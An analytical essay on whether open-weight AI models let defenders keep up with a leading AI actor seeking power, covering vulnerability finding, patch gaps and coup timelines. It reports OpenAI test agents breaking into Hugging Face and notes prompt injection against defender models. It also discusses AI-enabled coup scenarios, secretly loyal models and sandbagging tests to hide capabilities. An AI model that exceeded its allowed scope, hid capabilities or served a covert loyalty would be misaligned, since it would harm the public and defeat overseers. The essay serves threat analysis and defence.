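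Defenders can design their systems so that an attacker needs more than one flaw. Mozilla's Firefox browser isolates each website from the rest of the computer, so an attacker tries to combine a flaw in the code that displays pages with a flaw in the isolation. If each kind of flaw were independently available 9% of the time, both would be available less than 1% of the time.

A single repair can also stop several attacks. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) shows this for prompts that make AI systems misbehave, where many prompts exploit the same mistake. The same reasoning applies to software. If ten flaws share a cause and the defender has an independent 30% chance of finding each, it has a 97% chance of finding at least one. It may then be able to fix the cause and so close all ten, including some that only a better model would have found.

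Defenders also need to repair flaws as fast as they find them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats discovery and repair as separate bottlenecks, and in its model a flaw attracts more attackers the longer it stays open. A team that finds 100 flaws a week and repairs 30 adds 70 to its backlog every week.

Open models seem to be good at repairing known software flaws. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of what language models can do in security research, the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80% of the flaws in a benchmark drawn from real software, compared with 81% to 84% for the closed models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Improvements in the leader's AI don't make a known flaw harder to fix, so this part of the defender's work is close to absolute sufficiency.

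### Whether weaker models find the same flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and build working attacks with little human help. Anthropic didn't release the model to the public, but gave selected companies early access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws.

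Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in Firefox. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla concluded that defenders could now win "decisively". The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026), assuming that defenders can repair the flaws and get the repairs to users quickly.

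Glasswing worked because the company with the best AI wanted to help these defenders. A leader trying to seize power would not help its opponents. Some defenders were already left out in April. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) notes that Chinese firms couldn't use Mythos Preview or the best public American models and relied on domestic ones that were further behind. For defenders in that position, it matters whether a weaker model would find the same flaws. Several groups tested this on flaws that Mythos Preview had made famous.

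The most encouraging results came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder, Fort, tested eight small or cheap models, most of them open, on the piece of code containing a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight spotted it, including a model with only 3.6 billion active parameters. Results varied on a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD. One open model worked out the whole problem and proposed essentially the right repair, while another that had done well on FreeBSD called the code safe.

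Giving a model the right few lines of code makes a flaw much easier to find, and some of the models would have reported a flaw even if there were none. When Fort gave six models the repaired FreeBSD code, three open ones still reported a flaw in every run, and only one model was right every time. Programmers responsible for millions of lines of code would waste a lot of time checking such false alarms.

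*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, another security company, describes a harder test of the same two flaws. Semgrep gave whole files to three leading closed models and two that it classed as open source, and none of the five reliably found either flaw. When Semgrep narrowed the search to the faulty function, Qwen 3.6-plus, one of the two classed as open source, matched the best closed models on the FreeBSD flaw in six of eight attempts. At least for this flaw, the weaker model's main difficulty was locating the faulty code.

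*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) extended the test to six flaws, again telling each model which files to search. GPT-5.5 found two of the six and Claude Opus 4.7 found one. The open model Kimi K2 suggested many possible flaws, but none was among the six.

Better software around the model can make up for some of this. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that a simple scanning program found the FreeBSD flaw without being told where to look, using models as small as the one with 3.6 billion active parameters. A critic in the discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objected that AISLE had found only the easier of the two flaws this way. In June 2026, *Code-Augur* described a more elaborate system that ran on the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The system found a flaw in wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library, that Mythos Preview had reported first. The search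 took 2.25 hours and cost $1.39.

These results suggest that finding flaws depends partly on luck and partly on ability. Models also miss different flaws. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes another company's test in which Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none. A defender should therefore find more flaws by searching with several open models than by running the same one repeatedly. But finding the subtler flaws seems to require either a better model or a lot of guidance. All these tests began with flaws that Mythos Preview had already found, so we can't tell from them how many others a weaker model would miss.

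By September, the open model GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview on at least one test. Anthropic tested both models on flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at building attacks. That would suit defenders, who need to find and repair flaws far more often than exploit them. It also fits Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which reports that Mythos Preview's clear jump was in exploiting flaws. But Z.ai has an interest in the result, and finding known flaws may be easier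 than finding new ones.

AISI describes the months before open models catch up as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can repair software flaws before everyone else can find them. If the leading AI actor were hostile, it could use those months to search its opponents' software for flaws, keep them secret and exploit them before an open model exposed them.

### The race to install repairs

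A repair doesn't protect a computer until someone installs it. In the flaw model, a defender who has found 99% of the flaws but installed repairs for only 70% still has 270 that the attacker can use.

A fix can help the attacker. Firefox's code is public, and Mozilla often publishes a fix there before the updated browser reaches users. This delay is called the patch gap. During it, someone who studies the fix may be able to work out what was wrong and attack anyone who hasn't received the update.

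Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open model, used public security fixes to build working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours for each attack, and the fastest took 12. Each cost about $1,000 in computing.

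The cost is low partly because it excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Similar attacks on Chrome failed despite a similar budget. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

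Still, defenders have less time than they used to. Turning a fix into an attack once took scarce expertise or access to a frontier model, so few people could do it. If an attacker needs two days to do this and a hospital installs each update a week after the fix becomes public, the hospital is exposed for five days every time. Some criminals are already this fast. Digital Today cites Google's *M-Trends 2026* report, in which attackers used one newly disclosed flaw after 20 hours and another in under ten.

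Keeping the code secret wouldn't solve the problem. Anthropic had earlier given 21 security updates for the closed-source core of Microsoft Windows to Mythos Preview, which turned 8 into complete attacks. The model also built 8 working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes.

The legal scholar Peter Swire has argued that publishing code helps defenders more than hackers, because software flaws are hard to keep secret and publicity encourages programmers to fix them. That could still be true over months or years, but it is less convincing for the few days between publishing a fix and installing it.

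Mozilla and Google now release browser updates every week. Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla also plans to spread out fixes for different layers of the browser, so that an attacker who works out one flaw gets less help finding the next. Mozilla already waits until users have a fix before publishing some of the tests that would reveal the flaw. A hospital benefits from these changes only if it installs updates quickly, but many institutions test each update first in case it breaks something they depend on.

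Open models also expose the hospital to more attackers, because criminals can use GLM-5.3 against it while it defends itself against the leader. The leader's offices would face the same attacks if they ran ordinary software, but the leader would have better AI to defend them.

Anthropic expects powerful models to eventually help defenders more than attackers, once people routinely use them to fix code before releasing it, but it warns that the transition may be "tumultuous". A leading AI actor that wanted to use a cyber advantage would have good reason to act during the transition.

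### How Hugging Face used an open model

Some attacks will get through, so defenders also have to notice them, work out what happened and cut off the attacker's access. In July 2026, Hugging Face had to do this against AI agents from OpenAI.

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the intrusion mainly to "a highly capable, internal-only research model", with some involvement by GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face was therefore defending itself against AI that nobody outside OpenAI could use, although it didn't know this at the time.

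The agents got in through the system that processes user-uploaded datasets, stole credentials, and moved into other parts of Hugging Face's network over a weekend. According to Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*, which quotes the company's later account, they spent roughly two and a half days inside. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that they gained administrator control over parts of the internal systems and could have changed private source code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the models it hosts for the public.

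AI helped Hugging Face notice the break-in. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses an unnamed language model to pick out the security alerts that matter. Several alerts together revealed the attack.

The investigators then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first sent the records to leading closed models through the developers' online services. The services' safety filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. So Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

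The company used AI agents running on GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It says this took hours instead of the usual days. A later account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says GLM-5.2 also helped decipher most of the attacking agents' encrypted material. Because the model ran in-house, neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company.

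Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. As Willison recounts, OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that they had already been cancelled because of the attack.

In this case, a defender used an older open model, GLM-5.2, against stronger AI that its developer had not released. But GLM-5.2 mostly worked on records that the agents had already left behind. Like the journalist's copied documents, those records don't get harder to read when the attacker's AI improves. The company hasn't said that GLM-5.2 detected the attack, and no model kept the agents out.

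Hugging Face chose GLM-5.2 because nobody could refuse to let the company use it, not because it was better than the closed models. In July the refusals were an unintended effect of safety filters, and OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders. During a power grab, a leader could deliberately refuse its opponents access. Hugging Face advises other organisations to test a capable model on their own machines before they need it, and adds that it isn't arguing against safety measures on closed models.

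Most organisations would find this harder than Hugging Face did. Hugging Face already had the servers and staff who understood AI, while a hospital might have neither. The agents also weren't trying to disable Hugging Face. If the leading AI actor were hostile, it might have erased the records or shut down the machines the investigators needed.

The defender's model could also become a target. An attacker can hide instructions in a file or log, hoping that an AI agent will read and obey them. When CAISI tried publicly known attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, none succeeded. The model also withstood more of CAISI's own attacks than other open models did, but fewer than the American closed models did. A leading AI actor could test attacks on its own copy of GLM-5.2 until one worked.

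Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded from the incident that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos, of the safety nonprofit SaferAI, called this overstated, saying that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

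Delangue is right that a working defence is easy to copy. Once one company has worked out how to investigate an attack with GLM-5.2, others can download the same model and follow the same steps. But this helps them only if the next attack is similar enough, and attackers have a strong incentive to change their methods. Papadatos's objection is mostly about how slowly institutions change, so a better open model wouldn't resolve it unless the hospital also let the model help install updates and replace old equipment.

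Papadatos thinks the industry shouldn't release dangerous capabilities openly. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. The lack of refusals makes GLM-5.2 useful to criminals, and it is also why Hugging Face could use the model.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives less weight to the AI on either side. It finds that the lasting lessons are old ones, such as isolating machines that run other people's code, giving each account as little access as possible, and replacing credentials often. These measures limit the damage from an intrusion, and a defender doesn't need the best AI to take them.

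### Physical force

A leader that can't disable its opponents' computers could still send soldiers or drones. Against these, the defender may have advantages that don't depend on AI. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) cites the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz for the view, common among strategists, that a defender can usually win with fewer resources than the attacker. In the paper's model, fighting also damages the territory the attacker wants. A leader that has to destroy a country's factories to capture them gains less by winning.

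Numbers can make up for worse weapons. In Lanchester's square law, a standard model of combat, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. If better AI made each of the leader's drones four times as effective, an opponent with twice as many drones would be equally strong, and one with four times as many could match a sixteenfold advantage. Real battles often fit this model badly, but it shows why a country with weaker AI and more factories might be able to defend itself. Terrain can also help, since an army defending mountains or a city can force the attacker through a few narrow routes.

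Breaking into computers doesn't always give an attacker control over physical things. *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) analysed the costs and benefits of Stuxnet, a cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme. It found that attackers have less of an advantage against physical infrastructure than against information networks, and that the skill of the organisations involved matters a great deal.

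Other technologies favour the attacker so strongly that better AI may not protect the defender. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives missiles as a likely example. It adds that even a very good model of proteins might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. In these areas, a trailing open model would do little to protect the leader's opponents, and the leader's better model might offer little protection too.

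This is much less certain than the evidence on software. Researchers can run GLM-5.3 against six versions of Firefox and count the successes, but nobody has fought a war with drones controlled by this year's best AI on one side and last year's on the other. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) treats the effect of drone swarms on warfare as an open question. Older wars in which the worse-equipped side held out are only a rough guide, because the better-equipped side still had to rely on human soldiers and commanders.

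Numbers and terrain also help most against a foreign invader. In a coup, the leading AI actor may already command most of the country's army, and its opponents would then have fewer weapons as well as weaker AI.

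## How fast a power grab finishes compared with how fast open models catch up

Whether open models catch up in time depends a lot on how the leading AI actor tries to take power. A better open model expected in seven months won't help the opposition if a coup is over in a week. If the leader instead spends years weakening the courts and the legislature, the opposition may get several new models before the leader has finished.

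The fullest account of the possible routes is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It concerns AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. AI was far from this at the time. On episode 46 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the number "very made up".

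### Three ways to take over a country

In a military coup, officers use part of the army to remove the government, and they rarely have to defeat the rest of the army. In *Seizing Power*, a book Davidson draws on, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid killing each other and to end up on the winning side, so they go along with whoever they expect to win. Orbach's (2017) review of the book compares this to swaying a hesitant politician by convincing him that everyone else has already decided how to vote.

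Coup plotters capture a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them and occupy a few important buildings. If nobody objects, the announcement starts to look true. Some plotters have called the top commanders to a meeting, told them that everyone present had already agreed to the coup, and waited to see whether anyone spoke up. A tenth of the army can be enough for this. The rest may prefer the old government, but soldiers who don't know what their colleagues think have good reason to keep quiet.

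Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Forethought worries that replacing soldiers with robots would remove this protection. The army might buy robots that obey the head of state even when an order is illegal. The robots' developer might have secretly trained them to obey him. Or someone with much better AI for hacking might break into them, perhaps through a flaw that many robots share because the same AI designed them. As with human soldiers, a minority could be enough. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if 10% of the robots obeyed the plotter and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

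An elected leader can also take power gradually, by filling the courts and the legislature with supporters and changing the law until nobody can stop him. Political scientists call this an executive coup or self-coup. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. A leader with better AI than his opponents could use it to win elections, find legal loopholes and decide which opponents to prosecute. He could also replace officials who might refuse his orders with obedient AI.

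The third route is to build a new armed force. Today this is slow and hard to hide because it takes many people. Companies have rarely staged coups, and Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has tried. Arms manufacturers need soldiers to use their weapons, and each supplies only part of an army's equipment. An AI company might need no soldiers and have no serious competitors. Forethought argues that such a company could do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, with no human employees who might report the work.

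The new force wouldn't have to look like an army in advance. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds factories and general-purpose robots for ordinary business. When the government tries to break the company up, its chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny drones, then uses the drones against key military and government officials.

### What exclusive access and loyal AI contribute

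Open models directly reduce only one of the advantages Forethought describes, exclusive access to the best AI. Forethought expects developers to share their AI late, if at all, and warns that once progress accelerates, "a delay of months could represent an enormous capabilities gap".

A leader can also benefit from AI that openly obeys only him, even if it is no better than his opponents' AI. Davidson imagines the United States rushing robots into its army during a crisis with China. The president insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and wins the political fight over it. He doesn't need brilliant strategic advice, because the plan is obvious. His opponents might have equally good AI, but they couldn't install it in the robots because the government controls the hardware, so even open models with no lag wouldn't stop this coup.

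Secret loyalty, where an AI appears to serve an institution while working for someone else, is harder to arrange. The head of an AI company could order its AI researchers to make the next generation of models loyal to him. Those models would pass the loyalty on to later ones, and eventually to the military systems they helped design. But an army would use hundreds of different AI systems, and its contractors would review the designs. Davidson thinks it might be too difficult to keep control of them all. Auditors are more likely to miss the loyalty if their AI is much weaker than the company's.

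Davidson is much less sure that a head of state could succeed with exclusive access alone. He thinks the most obvious use of it would be to ask the AI how to get loyal systems into the army and the government. This weakens the case for relying on open models to catch up, because a leader who uses a seven-month lead to install loyal robots still has them when the lead runs out.

### A rule for the timing

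Suppose the leader's AI gains some capability at time 0. The leader makes the first open move at time S, and after a further consolidation time C nobody can reverse the power grab. Open models reach the same capability at time L, and defenders then need time U to put it to use. They are ready in time only if

L + U < S + C.

For example, suppose L is 7 months, which would fit a published lag of six months plus one month of private use. Suppose U is 3 months, which covers finding the computers, testing the model and teaching people to work with it. The defenders are then ready at month 10.

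| Power grab | First open move | Time to consolidate | Irreversible at | Defenders are ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military coup | Month 1 | 1 week | Month 1.2 | Almost 9 months too late |
| Gradual removal of checks | Month 1 | 4 years | Month 49 | 39 months early |
| The same, but loyal robots take over the army at month 8 | Month 1 | 7 months | Month 8 | 2 months too late |
| Coup by a secretly built drone force | Month 18 | 1 week | Month 18.2 | 8 months early |

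The coups in the first and last rows both take a week, but the plotters in the last row need a long time to prepare. Many of the military routes would also need long preparation. Nobody can seize a robot army until the state has bought one, and open models could catch up with a capability while the military is still buying the robots. Once the robots are in service, though, a leader whose AI suddenly becomes good enough to hack them could strike within weeks.

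The rule assumes that defenders need the same capability as the leader, but they may need less or more. If a model from three months earlier is good enough to expose the plot, L falls to 4 months and the defenders are ready at month 7. If defence is harder than attack, they have to wait longer.

### Why a leader might hurry

By month 10, the leader's AI has also improved, so having an open model ready in time isn't enough for contests of strategy. In the four-year example, the opposition gets 39 months of useful help searching copied government contracts for fraud, but the strategic advice it gets from the open model may be worse than the leader's the whole time.

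A leader who needs to be the only one with a working capability until the operation ends has to start by month L + U − C. With the same numbers, a one-week coup could start as late as month 9, and an eight-month operation as late as month 2. A four-year campaign couldn't finish before others caught up, so its leader would have to rely on AI that kept improving or on loyal systems installed along the way.

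The prospect of an open model catching up could therefore make a leader act sooner. But if the leader is pulling further ahead, or expects to be able to replace human soldiers soon, it has a reason to wait.

Hurrying is also risky for the leader, because an AI that seems loyal may be pursuing its own goals. Filan suggested to Davidson that the head of a laboratory, who already has a comfortable life, might not accept even a 5% chance of this. Davidson agreed that a plotter would probably want to rush his AI into the army, and that worries about the AI's real goals could hold him back. But Davidson expects companies to deploy their AI widely anyway, because they won't be worried enough.

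Forethought also thinks many potential plotters are opportunists who would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear chance. Open models could discourage them by making that chance smaller and shorter, but could also make someone who has already decided to seize power act sooner. Nobody has evidence about which effect would be larger.

### How long coups take

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists coup attempts around the world, about half of which succeeded. A later version of the dataset has 245 successful coups between 1950 and 2024, according to the dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival*. The dataset includes only "illegal and overt attempts" by the army or other elites inside the state to unseat the executive, so it leaves out most gradual removals of checks on power.

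Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. This threshold doesn't measure how long coups take, since plotters who capture the capital in an afternoon must still hold power for a week to be counted as successful. But the threshold would make little sense if it usually took months to find out who had won.

Singh's theory also implies that plotters should move quickly. Their announcement works because loyal officers don't yet know how many others agree with them, and each extra day gives those officers time to find out. A week is therefore a reasonable guess for how long it takes to seize the government. At that speed, a model released during the coup makes no difference. Defenders have to use models they have already downloaded, perhaps to check whether a broadcast is false or to message undecided officers.

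### How long it takes to remove the checks on a leader

Gradual power grabs vary much more in speed. *Disruption or Erosion?* tried to divide past declines in democracy into fast and slow ones, using cut-offs from one to ten years. Five years worked best, but the speed of decline still varied widely within each group. The four years in the example would count as fairly fast by that cut-off.

V-Dem, a research institute that rates how democratic countries are, studied democracies that broke down and later recovered. In most of these cases, the decline reversed within an average of about five years. But this average leaves out countries that never recovered, so it doesn't measure how long an elected leader usually needs to make his power permanent.

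A leader may also move faster than past averages suggest. V-Dem's latest report, as summarised by Democracy Without Borders, calls the speed of American democracy's decline under Donald Trump's second presidency "unprecedented in modern history" and finds that Congress's power to constrain the president is at its lowest in over 100 years. V-Dem still classes the United States as a democracy, although a less liberal one than before, so this is not a completed power grab. But it suggests that a leader can remove some checks quickly without the kind of AI that Forethought describes.

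AI could speed this up further. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully, and cheap AI labour would let them investigate, prosecute and monitor many more people. Other steps depend on the calendar, such as waiting for an election or for a judge to retire. If AI shortened the four-year campaign to one year, it would end at month 13, and defenders who were ready at month 10 would have three months left instead of 39. If AI shortened it to eight months, those defenders would be ready a month too late.

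### A state that outgrows the rest of the world

A state might dominate other countries without attacking them. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the country that leads in AI could keep growing until other economies hardly mattered. It calls its conclusions tentative.

The idea depends on AI and robots that can do nearly all work. A country could then use its output to make more workers as well as more machines, so a larger economy might grow faster than a smaller one, even in percentage terms. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

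Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, t is time and k determines how quickly growth speeds up. Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and everyone else, trading as a single bloc, has 40%. By the time the country's economy has doubled, it has 67% of world output. By the time it has grown tenfold, it has 86%, and after a hundredfold increase it has 98%.

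This works only if a country starts with more than half of world output, because otherwise the rest of the world could trade together and grow faster. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. A share of a quarter can't grow eightfold, but if the American economy became eight times larger relative to the rest of the world, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73% of world output.

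The leading country would also have to stop others from copying its technology, which Forethought considers the biggest obstacle. Foreign companies could learn from the answers of AI models they paid to use, or buy a robot and take it apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn more by helping foreign factories build robots than by refusing to. A government could ban these sales, but its companies would lose money. Forethought thinks a small group that had already seized power in the United States might accept that loss, or that the United States and its allies might accept it together to outgrow authoritarian countries.

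Open models make copying even easier, since any country can download one and use it in its own factories. There would probably be time for them to help. Forethought doesn't estimate how long a state would need, but as a rough calculation, if the leading country had 70% of world output and its economy doubled every year while other economies doubled every two years, it would take about four years to reach 90%.

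The same delay puts a rival at a greater disadvantage when growth is faster. If a rival's economy is always ten months behind the leader's, the leader's economy stays about 1.8 times as large when both double every year, and about a thousand times as large when both double every month.

A company would find it harder to outgrow the world. Forethought imagines one that starts with $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital and has nine months to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion before a rival matches its AI. Its capital would have to double every month. Forethought expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AI could do all human work, and at that speed the company would need nearly nine years. Forethought later added that faster doubling was more plausible if a software intelligence explosion came first.

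Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, makes the fair objection that similar work by the researcher Damon Binder shows explosive industrial growth is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is.

Others think a short lead could be enough. One commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a head start of "Years definitely, months maybe", partly because automated research would be easier to keep secret. The commenter assumes that the rest of the world wouldn't attack or impose a very strong trade embargo, but rivals who watched a country pull ahead for four years might well do either.

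The leading country could also make a temporary lead permanent. Forethought points out that only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that used its lead to claim most of the energy and materials in the solar system would keep them after other countries caught up with its technology.

### When defenders find out too late

Defenders can't respond to a power grab they haven't noticed. Suppose they discover it at time D and only then start preparing. They also have to wait for the open model if it isn't out yet, so they are ready in time only if

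max(L, D) + U < S + C,

where max(L, D) means whichever of the two dates is later.

In the example of the secret drone force, the coup becomes irreversible at month 18.2. If the defenders discover it at month 16, they aren't ready until month 19. The open model they need has been available since month 7, so an earlier release wouldn't help. If they had already installed a model and practised with it, U would be only two weeks and they would be ready at month 16.5. Against a secret plot, defenders may gain more from preparing early than from a shorter lag.

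The leader can also hide how good its AI is. Forethought warns that a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests to hide a dangerous capability from outsiders. An executive coup happens mostly in public but can be difficult to recognise, because each step may be legal or at least arguably so. Davidson says that even in Venezuela it is hard to say exactly when the coup took place.

Discovering a secret loyalty could take years. Davidson suggests that a new testing method might expose one five years after the company trained the model, which would be too late if the company had used the model in a coup after two years. But a surviving copy of the model stays the same while tests improve, so the risk of exposure grows with time. The company would have good reason to lock up or destroy old copies, and to act before a better test came along. An open model could help outsiders run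 the tests, but they would still need access to the closed model.

### What can reverse a successful power grab

Coup plotters who have held the government for a week can still lose it. ICNC's *Civil Resistance Against Coups* (2017) reports that civilians have challenged coups dozens of times in recent decades through mass protest and noncooperation. Davidson cites a coup in Ghana after which the country did so badly, and so many people were dissatisfied, that the soldiers handed power back to a more democratic government.

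Democracies also recover from gradual takeovers. V-Dem finds that 46% of the declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023 led to a breakdown and then a recovery. In the last 30 years, 54% of the democracies that broke down recovered, and V-Dem concludes that recoveries are becoming more common. The Caravel's *Report Paints a Sobering Picture for the Future of Democracy* lists Bolivia, the Maldives and Zambia as recent examples, while Brazil and Poland reversed their declines before democracy broke down.

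These recoveries change how we should read the timing rule, because an ordinary coup may remain reversible for years, while the coup in the first row of the table became irreversible after a week. If a coup is still reversible in month 10, an open model that defenders can use from then on might still help them document abuses, keep independent newspapers running or organise a general strike.

Past coups were reversible largely because the new rulers needed soldiers and civilians to cooperate. Forethought argues that strikes and civil disobedience might stop working once a ruler could replace the strikers with AI. A coup might then become permanent almost as soon as it succeeded, whereas today it would remain reversible for years.

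A ruler would probably pass through a stage where he had a robot army but few other robots, and still needed people to run the power stations, harvest the crops and repair the army. Those people could use open models to organise against him, but they would lose bargaining power with every job he handed over to loyal AI.

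## Who releases the strongest open models and what could make them stop

A saved copy of an open model keeps working, but it falls further behind the frontier every month. Using open models as a check on the leader therefore requires someone to keep releasing better ones. At the end of 2026, most companies releasing the best open models are Chinese.

### The developers

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open model on Artificial Analysis's index in late November. People Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls it the world's largest open model. It had led the index for a few weeks at most. On 20 October, Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (2026) listed Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro as the best open model on the index.

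The comparisons in the table come from Tom's Hardware, Brand and Lambert, Epoch AI's cyber index and Raschka's estimates of the lag, so they aren't all on the same scale.

| Developer | Country | Recent open model | How it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (autumn 2026) | Highest open score, 47 points |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (autumn 2026) | Highest open score on 20 October |
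| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Best open model at hacking in October |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1 Flash (October 2026) | Very good at programming for its price |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | 27 points behind the top, but small |
| Amazon | US | Ergo (late 2026) | 84 days further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Reflection | US | Beam 1.0 (October 2026) | Strongest American model with a permissive licence in October |
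| Nvidia | US | Nemotron 3.5 Super (October 2026) | Strong for its size |
| Thinking Machines | US | Inkling 2 Mini (November 2026) | 27 points behind the top, but small |

Several other companies publish weights. Tencent, also Chinese, released a preview of its Hy4 model in August, and OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* reports that the company has promised the weights of the full version. Google hasn't added to its open Gemma family since April. Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* points out that the French company Mistral attaches varying conditions to commercial use.

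### How the lag grows after a stop

Suppose the best open model is three months behind the frontier when its developer stops releasing models. If nobody else releases a better open model, the lag will be fifteen months a year later.

If the developer of the strongest open models stops releasing them, other open developers limit how far open models fall behind the frontier. If open models are L months behind when the releases stop, and the best remaining developer is always M months behind, then t months later the lag is the smaller of L + t and M.

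By Raschka's figures, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo about six. Xiaomi led the open models about a month before Moonshot did, so we assume Xiaomi would stay four months behind the frontier. If the three leading Chinese developers stopped releasing open models, our guess is that the remaining developers would be five months behind, and the table uses that figure.

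| Months since the stop | Only Moonshot stops | Three leading developers stop | All Chinese developers stop | Everyone stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 12 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 |

Losing one developer would hardly matter, and losing all the Chinese ones would double the lag. But this assumes that the American developers don't depend on the Chinese ones. Brand and Lambert note that Nvidia has long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to train its own. Thinking Machines built the base of its first Inkling model independently, but started its post-training with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. These companies could keep using the Chinese models they had already downloaded, but they would get no newer ones. Their lag would then probably grow beyond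 six months.

### When a model seems too dangerous to release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. Axios reported that the company had trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and wanted time to test and strengthen its safeguards. Until then, only selected security partners could use the model's most sensitive abilities. Gabriel Wagner, who studies AI governance at Concordia AI, said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously delayed the release of weights publicly for safety reasons.

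The two-week delay helped defenders somewhat. Z.ai published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, according to Abdullahi, and offered to scan other projects. The delay also added little to a lag of several months.

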